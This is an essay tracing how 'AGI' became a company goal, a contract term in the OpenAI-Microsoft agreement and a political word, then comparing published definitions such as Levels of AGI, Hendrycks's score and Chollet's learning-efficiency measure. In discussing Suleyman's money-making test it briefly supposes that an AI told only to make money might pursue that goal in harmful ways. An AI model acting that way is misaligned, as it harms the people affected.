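The variety of standards also makes it easier for Kurzweil to claim success. In April 2026 he told the HumanX conference in San Francisco that the definition of AGI may be vague but that it will certainly arrive by 2029, according to Lee Bo-hee (2026) in the *Seoul Shinmun*. He is writing a book for publication that year, with a title that translates roughly as *AGI Is Here!* His certainty would be justified only if AGI will arrive by then under every reasonable definition, and he had allowed for a delay under his own strictest one. It would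 be fairest to judge his 2005 forecast by the test he chose then, and to treat the claim that machines will outdo everyone at everything by 2029 as a prediction he made in 2024.

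## How did AGI become a company goal, a contract term and a political word?

AGI spread beyond a small group of enthusiasts largely because some of them, and people they influenced, founded companies to build it. In 2007, by Goertzel's estimate, very few mainstream AI researchers wanted to discuss the subject. By 2019 a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined the term, and in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a national programme to build AGI. The founders had wanted a goal ambitious enough to attract researchers and rich backers, and the commission wanted a goal for the US to reach before China. Only the contract needed a precise definition, because rights worth billions of dollars would change hands when AGI arrived.

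### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg was one of the people who had come up with the name AGI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) had persuaded him, around 2001, that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. He settled on about 2028 as his own date for AGI and has more or less kept to it. His first-hand account is good evidence that Kurzweil influenced him, and the forecast of exponential growth was the stronger half of Kurzweil's argument.

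Kurzweil's circle also helped DeepMind find money. In 2006, Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped launch the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 summit and met Thiel through it. His fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Hassabis later recalled that they needed someone crazy enough to fund an AGI company, and that he got Thiel's attention by talking about chess.

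None of this shows that Kurzweil himself helped DeepMind. Published accounts of Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 don't seem to give him a part in it, though he had joined Google in December 2012.

The goal did affect what DeepMind built. In 2015 its researchers published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score, using the same settings for every game. This looks like a small-scale version of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, in which one agent collects rewards in many environments. Engineers who only wanted the best possible player of one game would probably have written something more specialised. The goal still left DeepMind free to pursue narrow projects when they seemed useful, such as AlphaGo, which played only Go and beat a leading professional in 2016.

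### OpenAI and "economically valuable work"

OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 as a rival to Google because Google was ahead in AI. Elon Musk, a co-founder, later sued OpenAI. At the trial in April 2026, he testified that Google had had all the money, computers and talent, with "no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

OpenAI's founding announcement used the term "human-level AI", as McCarthy and Nilsson had, rather than AGI. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the mission descriptions from OpenAI's annual tax returns, which the US tax authority can use to decide whether a nonprofit deserves its tax exemption. In 2016 the goal was to advance "digital intelligence". In 2021 it became "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and only the 2024 return uses "artificial general intelligence". That return also dropped the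 earlier references to safety. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

OpenAI has since described its history as if it had used the term from the start. In its April 2025 reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) told the court that its one mission since December 2015 had been to ensure that AI "with the ability to outperform humans", or AGI, benefits everyone. The aim may well have been constant, but the definition is so loose that it could cover Deep Blue, which outperformed humans at chess. The looseness probably suited a company accused of abandoning its original purpose.

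The definition of AGI that other people quote comes from OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

This definition suits a company well. Customers already pay for economically valuable work, so progress towards the goal is also progress towards revenue, and investors can estimate the potential market from the world's wages. The definition leaves out most of what people do unpaid, which a company has less reason to automate, and it avoids the argument about whether machines have minds. Because OpenAI never listed the work that counts or set a figure for "most", it could announce progress for years and nobody could show that it had missed the target. Nilsson's employment test is also based on paid work, but he meant it as a measurement.

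The vagueness matters more for a promise elsewhere in the Charter. OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chance of reaching a goal that it hadn't defined exactly and, if the chance was high enough, act against its own commercial interest.

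The promise is missing from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published eight years later. It kept the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but used the term "AGI" only twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter. Altman expected periods of working with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems, a much weaker commitment. By then "AGI" had also become the name of an industry. When OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control, it referred to Anthropic and Musk's company X.ai as "other AGI labs".

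### The AGI clause

Musk also testified that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm with a limit on its profits, which would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". OpenAI put a related idea into its agreement with Microsoft, which invested in the company in July 2019. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. The contract, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, defines AGI in almost the same words as the Charter, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

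Under the clause, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and the resulting system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, as VentureBeat reported from OpenAI's published rules. This was a safeguard for the nonprofit, because Microsoft could earn money from ordinary products but would have no claim on a technology that might replace most human work. It also meant that OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to the technology by declaring that it had attained AGI.

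A vague definition became a serious problem once the technology was valuable. In 2023 the two companies agreed on a much more concrete one, according to a report in The Information that Willison quotes. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older wording about commercially valuable work.

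The profit threshold is a poor definition of intelligence, because a company could earn $100 billion from one popular narrow product, while a machine that could do any job would fail the test if competition drove its price down to almost nothing. It makes more sense as a contract term. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, and this rule let them keep their access until the technology could earn enough to pay them everything they were owed. The rule also put AGI, as the contract defined it, years away, because OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

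Even this test was less objective than it sounds, because OpenAI's systems only had to be able to generate the profits, not to have already done so, and somebody would have had to forecast whether they could. Reports also differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. A source quoted by The Decoder said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, while The Information later described a risk that OpenAI's board could cut off access before then.

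Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration and that the clause had raised tensions between the companies. They rewrote it on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI also changed its corporate structure. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would have had several effects:

- Microsoft would stop receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue.
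- It would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.
- It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

Under the agreement, Microsoft's exclusive rights would also end once AGI was declared. This was a large change in Microsoft's favour, because the original clause had excluded AGI from its licences altogether. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power. The companies thus based the rule that engineers had to apply day to day on computing power, which they could measure, and used AGI only for a declaration that might never be made.

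The Decoder noted that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use to judge whether AGI had been reached. It also pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he agreed to a deal that depended on it. The Reuters commentary *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that an opaque clause with so much money at stake made a contractual dispute "almost inevitable".

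The companies renegotiated instead. On 27 February 2026, they said in a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, they announced new terms. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032 but lose its exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider.

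| | 2019 contract | 2023 terms, as reported | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for AGI | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not published | None mentioned |
| Who decides | OpenAI's board | OpenAI | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Nobody mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models | Excludes AGI | Reports differ | Through 2032, AGI included | Through 2032, not exclusive |
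| Effect of AGI on revenue share | Not published | Not published | Ends it | None |

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that neither the panel nor any duty to announce AGI remained, which left the concept with almost no role beyond narrative. This is probably right, but the announcement also doesn't mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, which a verified AGI would also have ended. OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the company after its October 2025 restructuring, still gives AGI as the mission but no longer mentions excluding it from Microsoft's licences.

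AGI also came up at Musk's trial without being fully examined. He accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, and AGI is the central term in the charity's mission, but the judge barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. She told the court that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information. Lawyers could therefore argue over whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission without settling what AGI meant.

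### AGI in laws and official reports

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was its first recommendation of the year. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the defence secretary to give their supplies the highest national priority.

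The commission defined AGI as systems as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards, because a machine that only equalled people in every domain would meet the first but not the second, and it might arrive years earlier. Kurzweil's definitions also shifted between matching and surpassing people, but the commission wanted Congress to pay for AGI, and Congress would need to know which standard it was funding and when the work was finished. The journalist Garrison Lovely also objected that the commission had offered little evidence that China was running such a race.

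Congress put the term into defence law a year later. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee can do this without deciding exactly where AGI begins.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defined AGI as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. It warned readers not to confuse AGI with "general-purpose AI", the existing systems that the report covered. By contrast, a panel reporting to the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly that year urged the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider a new convention and agency for it.

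In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced AI for government testing. Its definition of "artificial superintelligence" includes systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, which many people would call AGI.

Lawmakers who wanted to impose duties on companies mostly avoided the term "AGI". The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A law that applied only to AGI would give every developer a reason to deny having built it. Training compute is a crude guide to what a model can do, but a company can work out in advance whether the law will cover its model.

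OpenAI still uses the word with politicians. Its public policy agenda, published in June (OpenAI, 2026), opens with the company's mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity.

### Marketing, ancestry and "deep hype"

Some critics study AGI mainly as a term that benefits the people who use it. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, treated it as a marketing term in *Artificial Power* (2025) and called the promise of AGI "the argument to end all arguments". If people believe a machine will soon cure diseases and fix the climate, objections to its electricity use or effect on wages look petty, and a company can always say the benefits are coming.

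People do argue this way. In his principles, for example, Altman explains buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue by citing a belief in "a future of universal prosperity". But AGI was never only a marketing term. For almost seven years, the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI had a clause that made ownership of technology depend on it.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the drive to build AGI grew out of overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Kurzweil is their leading example of a singularitarian, someone who expects and welcomes the Singularity, and Goertzel represents modern cosmism. Gebru and Torres traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which they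 believe had the same urge to rank people by intelligence and improve on humanity.

The history of DeepMind shows that the personal connections are real, but what follows from them is less clear. Gubrud reached the term separately, out of fear of an arms race, and a programmer who joins an AGI company today may never have heard of cosmism. The people in the bundle also want very different things, and knowing that Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both belong to it wouldn't help anyone predict how they differ. They helped start the Singularity Summit together, but Yudkowsky now campaigns to stop companies from building the machines that Kurzweil looks forward to.

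Gebru and Torres make a better argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. Engineers test a product against a statement of what it is for, and a machine meant to do everything has none. They would prefer systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can show to be safe for that purpose. Companies can reply that they test general systems for particular dangers, such as helping people make weapons. Those tests are worth doing, but they cover only the dangers that the testers have thought of.

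*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the most developed account of why the term is useful. The paper argues that ordinary hype makes people feel an opportunity is about to close, and disappointment usually follows. Deep hype is built on a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise in the present and the excitement can last for decades. Uncertainty helps to sustain it, because people don't know what AGI is, when it will come, what it will be used for or how much it will be worth, and each unknown leaves room for a story that attracts attention and investment. By contrast, everyone can see when a product with a narrow purpose, such as insulin, fails.

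Belsunces Gonçalves sees venture capital as central to this. Venture capitalists back companies that have no profits yet, hoping a few will grow enormously, so a vague promise of unlimited growth suits them better than a precise promise of a modest return. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that some investors present taking the risk as a duty to protect humanity's future, which makes private companies seem like the natural choice to steer that future and regulation seem like an obstacle.

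This explains very well why a vague term can be more useful than a clear one. The paper is less convincing about AGI as a whole. It is a theoretical paper based on statements by industry leaders, which can show what they promised but not what investors would have done without those promises. It also says that cyberlibertarians and longtermists have championed AGI since its conception, which fits Thiel much better than Gubrud. Some promises about AGI can also fail in public. Kurzweil's bet, for example, has written rules and a 2029 deadline.

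A distant goal can be useful to researchers even when it is vague. Nobody in 1955 could have defined a machine that simulates every feature of intelligence, but the Dartmouth proposal gave a field its name and a shared direction. The wish for one program that could learn many tasks led DeepMind to its Atari work, and other researchers could check the results without agreeing on a definition of AGI. The danger is that people mistake a research goal, such as building a machine that can learn anything, for a forecast. A claim that such a machine will exist in three years needs evidence.

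### Did the word move money or policy?

Investors might have funded the same research if its supporters had kept calling it human-level AI, or just AI. To show that the term "AGI" made a difference, we would need a case where somebody acted on it.

Microsoft's 2019 investment is weak evidence of this. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the AGI provision because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. If so, they were paying for technology they expected well before AGI, and they accepted the clause because it seemed unlikely to matter. The goal may have mattered more to OpenAI's researchers and founders, who needed a reason to work there, but that is much harder to document.

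The later negotiations are stronger evidence that the term had force. By 2025 the right to declare AGI gave OpenAI a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft protected itself by obtaining a panel to check any declaration and a licence that would survive it. That protection can't be priced separately, however, because the same agreement included a 27 per cent stake for Microsoft and a promise by OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

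There is less evidence that the idea of AGI has changed policy. Congress has not created the AGI programme that the commission recommended. In November 2025 President Trump ordered a national AI effort, the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its stated purpose was to speed up scientific discovery. Politicians seem able to spend money on AI without promising AGI. The Pentagon's steering committee is a clearer, though small, effect of the idea.

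The largest sum that may depend directly on AGI is in Amazon's deal with OpenAI. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* cited a report that Amazon would pay $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock-market listing. According to GeekWire, later filings name a listing as one trigger for the second payment. The other trigger is a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition the companies blacked out.

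Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that the hidden milestone isn't AGI. But his remark is about deals that end when OpenAI reaches AGI, so it doesn't rule out a payment that falls due at that point. Amazon's commitment expires at the end of 2028, and unless the companies publish the milestone's definition before then, outsiders won't know whether the $35 billion ever depended on AGI.

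## What do the main definitions of AGI require?

The milestone in Amazon's deal is secret, but several companies and researchers have published definitions of AGI. The best-known ones measure different things: paid work, the range of human thought, performance against skilled people, scores on adapted intelligence tests, and speed of learning. Each requires a list of tasks and a person or group to compare the machine with. They also differ on whether a machine must do physical work and whether it must keep learning after release.

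### Paid work

Under OpenAI's Charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and can "outperform humans" at most of the work that has economic value. The Charter doesn't specify which humans or what counts as outperforming them. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that "humans" in definitions like this could mean the best person at each task, someone picked at random, or an average of everybody. The most natural choice is the people who now hold the job, as in Nilsson's employment test, because they are the ones an employer would replace. "Outperform" could mean doing the work better, or equally well for less money. The Charter also requires autonomy, which most other definitions do not, and so excludes a machine that does excellent work only while someone supervises every step.

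Taken literally, OpenAI's Charter definition covers nursing, bricklaying and cooking. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) doubted that OpenAI meant to include such work, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant, since it came three years after the company published the Charter. The definition also doesn't mention learning, though most jobs require some, if only to find out how the employer does things. Altman's 2026 principles don't clarify either point, because they don't define AGI.

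Small differences in wording can greatly change what counts as AGI. Fletcher and Khan quote Google DeepMind's version, AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which excludes physical work and requires AI only to match people. They also quote Microsoft's description of AGI as the point at which AI can match people at all tasks, so a single task that AI couldn't do as well as people would mean it wasn't yet AGI.

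The Charter sets no test for AGI. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed the Economic Turing Test, which would suit the Charter's definition. An AI agent does a job for an employer who doesn't know it is an AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would say it had arrived once agents could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

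Whether a machine qualifies as AGI can depend on how jobs are weighted. Suppose an economy has 60 cleaners, drivers and care workers who earn $30,000 each, and 40 office workers who earn $90,000 each. A machine that can do only the office work covers 40 per cent of the jobs but two-thirds of the wages, so it passes by Mann's measure but not by a count of jobs. Weighting by money fits the phrase "economically valuable" better, but it gives little weight to badly paid work that a society can't do without.

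Hiring also depends on more than ability, since the law may reserve a job for a licensed person or customers may insist on one. Morris and colleagues therefore argue that a definition should concern what a system could do, whether or not anybody puts it to work. They also discuss a narrower economic test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. He would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million within several months. The test's advantage is that it is a long, complicated task in the real world, but an AI could pass it through one lucky investment, and an AI told only to make money might do so in harmful ways.

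### The full human range, or the typical one

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with "the full range of cognitive abilities that humans possess." He gave this definition in New Delhi in February 2026 and said it had never changed, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. It doesn't mention the economy or require physical work. "Humans" appears to mean humanity as a whole, so the range includes what only the best scientists and artists can do.

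Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, treats learning as a requirement for AGI. He has called continual learning a problem that "has not been cracked yet", CMSWire reports. In another interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he listed long-term memory and hierarchical planning among the abilities that models lacked, and complained that models were very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. On his definition, then, a machine that excels at mathematics but has a bad memory would not qualify as AGI.

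He proposed an "Einstein test" to show whether a system has reached this level. Developers would train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The cut-off avoids a serious problem with most tests of scientific ability, where a model can repeat an answer it has read.

The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for training, so a model might fail for lack of data. Someone would also have to state the problem, and asking the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity would give away part of the answer. The model would also start with a large clue, because Einstein had already published one of the main ideas in 1907, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.

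Even a clean result would be hard to interpret. Failure wouldn't show that a machine fell short of ordinary people, because almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed the test. A machine that passed would have shown only one of the extraordinary abilities that Hassabis's definition requires.

Shane Legg, his co-founder, set a lower bar, which he calls "minimal AGI". It requires an agent to do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do", as quoted in StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, a page about the company's podcast. He had used nearly the same words on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, where he added "possibly more".

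The reference human is therefore a typical person, much like the shoppers in Kurzweil's thought experiment. Physical tasks don't count. Legg doesn't mention learning in his definition, but people can typically learn a new game or remember what a colleague told them last week, so a machine that couldn't do these things would presumably not meet it.

Legg told Dwarkesh Patel that generality is hard to measure, because it is much easier to build a test for one specific skill than for general ability. Showing that a machine lacks generality is easier. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, note that one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A claim to minimal AGI becomes more believable the longer people search for such tasks without finding any, but no fixed number of tasks completed by the system proves it.

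The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes two levels above minimal AGI on Legg's scale, "full AGI" and then superintelligence. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including devising new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and is close to what Hassabis means by AGI. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, so he and Hassabis, who both co-founded DeepMind, could agree about every fact and still announce AGI several years apart.

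### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, wanted to define AGI in stages rather than by a single threshold, much as self-driving cars are rated by level of automation. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and related ideas, and concluded that AGI requires both generality and performance. Their grid has a row for each level of performance and separate columns for narrow and general systems.

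| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
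| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does a task at least as well as 90% of the comparison group. Above the Emerging level, that group includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine that writes English is compared with adults who are fluent and literate in English.

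To get a rating in the general column, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI". These ratings were estimates because there was no agreed set of tasks for testing the chatbots.

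They thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people, including Legg, had meant by AGI. Depending on the tasks, though, it could be much harder to reach than Legg's wording suggests. Most people match a median skilled adult only in the few things they have trained for. A machine that matched the median lawyer, accountant and programmer would have broader skills than any human.

They placed OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at Exceptional. That looks too high, because a machine that did most jobs better than the typical worker would outperform humans in the ordinary sense, even if it did not outperform 99% of them, as Exceptional requires.

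Under this scheme, a system must be able to learn new skills and ask for help when it needs it. Physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, so a system that people used only as a tool could count as AGI under their definition but not under OpenAI's.

"Levels of AGI" calls for a "living" benchmark, to which testers would keep adding tasks, but does not provide one. It suggests that a system should have to pass a very high share of the tasks, though probably not all. Because the paper specifies neither the tasks nor the share, two people can accept its whole scheme and still rate the same model differently.

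Another objection is that the grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five levels of generality, which, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are. The objection is fair, because a system that could handle a third of all cognitive tasks would be far more general than a chess program, and the grid has no good place for it.

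Still, a scale fits gradual progress better than a single threshold does. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Altman came to a similar view, saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

In March 2026, DeepMind researchers returned to the problem of missing measurements. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

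Their procedure has three steps:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers haven't seen.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. The testers plot where the system falls in the human distribution for each faculty.

The sample should represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education, such as an American high-school diploma. This comparison is very different from the one in the 2023 grid. Most of these adults can't program, so a mediocre programmer would rank near the top of this sample but near the bottom of a sample of programmers.

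Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be ((½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024). The actual share must be higher because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others (the g factor), but it would still be well below half.

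The paper sets no score at which a system becomes AGI, though a system that lagged behind people on any faculty would clearly lack human generality. The three systems it profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to fill them.

They also had to decide how to treat tools, because a history quiz doesn't test a system's memory if the system can search the web. They recommend testing the whole system with whatever tools its developers have built in, and giving the people in the sample the same tools. That is sensible for predicting how useful a system will be, but it means adding a search engine can raise a machine's measured intelligence.

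### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives both a list of abilities and a number. It requires an AGI's mental skills to be at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on about a century of research into how people's results on different mental tests correlate.

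Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
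| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
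| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One is to name the missing letter in "do_r". Another is to sort cards by an unstated rule, using feedback of "right" or "wrong" to work out the rule. To test memory storage, a grader might ask the system to summarise the ending of a story it read the day before. People grade the answers themselves, using the best tests available at the time, so different graders can reach different totals.

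Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 13 came from mathematics and reasoning and 10 from sight and hearing. Neither model could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness with very long context windows, which let a model consider more material at once. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model that rereads a project's entire history every morning can seem to remember it, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when the work takes weeks.

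The project's website, the Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI*, features the same two models. The best models of late 2026 are far ahead of GPT-5, which dates from 2025, so its score of 57 per cent does not show how close AI is to AGI now.

The definition excludes physical skill because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. The psychologists' full list has 16 broad abilities, and *A Definition of AGI* omits six sensory and physical ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The full list includes smell, touch and the control of movement. The definition also excludes economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues use a different term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that makes human labour obsolete, including physical work.

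The weights are the easiest part to criticize. Planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are each worth one point, and a machine that reacted slowly could lose as many points for speed as it would for being unable to reason at all. The theory may be excellent and still not determine how much each ability should count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of several AGI definitions, points out that psychologists developed the theory independently, but says that anyone who adapts and weights the tests for machines should disclose those choices.

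Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights would be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights have a fairly small effect. If memory storage counted for 20 per cent and the other weights shrank in proportion, GPT-5's score would drop from 57 to about 51. If memory storage didn't count at all, the score would rise to about 63.

Adding the scores matters more, because it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Multiplying the ten scores, as in a geometric mean, would give both models zero, because each scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile with the total, because a system that scored 90 per cent overall but had no memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. This problem affects only totals below 100 per cent, such as the ones people quote.

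The human standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100 per cent requires mastering every ability tested, which few graduates have done. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier attempts to measure progress, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without one, nobody can tell whether an ordinary graduate would score 95 or 75 per cent.

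### How quickly a system learns

A machine could score well on all these tests because its developers prepared it for everything in them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, argued that such scores would be weak evidence of intelligence. He distinguished skill from the ability to acquire it, because developers can give a machine any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

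Chollet uses chess to explain why people confuse skill with intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. The same inference fails for Deep Blue because its programmers did much of the learning. Chollet therefore defends critics who are accused of raising the standard whenever a machine masters another task. He argues that they were right to be unimpressed, because the intelligence was in the engineers who made the program.

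He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In simplified form, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the system has to go beyond what it and its developers already knew about the task. The full formula averages over all the tasks and the possible courses of training for each, giving more weight to tasks that people value.

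Suppose two players each reach a skill of 80 at a new card game. Both start with 10 units of prior knowledge, and the difficulty is 1. The first player needs 10 units of practice and scores 80 ÷ 20 = 4. The second needs 10,000 units and scores 80 ÷ 10,010, or about 0.008. They play equally well, but the first learned about 500 times as efficiently.

Chollet thinks intelligence must be measured over a human range of tasks, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure made no reference to humans. To compare a machine with a person fairly, he requires that both be able to learn the same tasks, start with similar knowledge and aim for the same level of skill. Whichever needs less experience to reach that level is more intelligent. A general AI would have a typical person's range, and one could measure how efficiently it reached the skill of a human expert. Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only valid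 definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly concludes that efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence but probably isn't all that people mean by the word.

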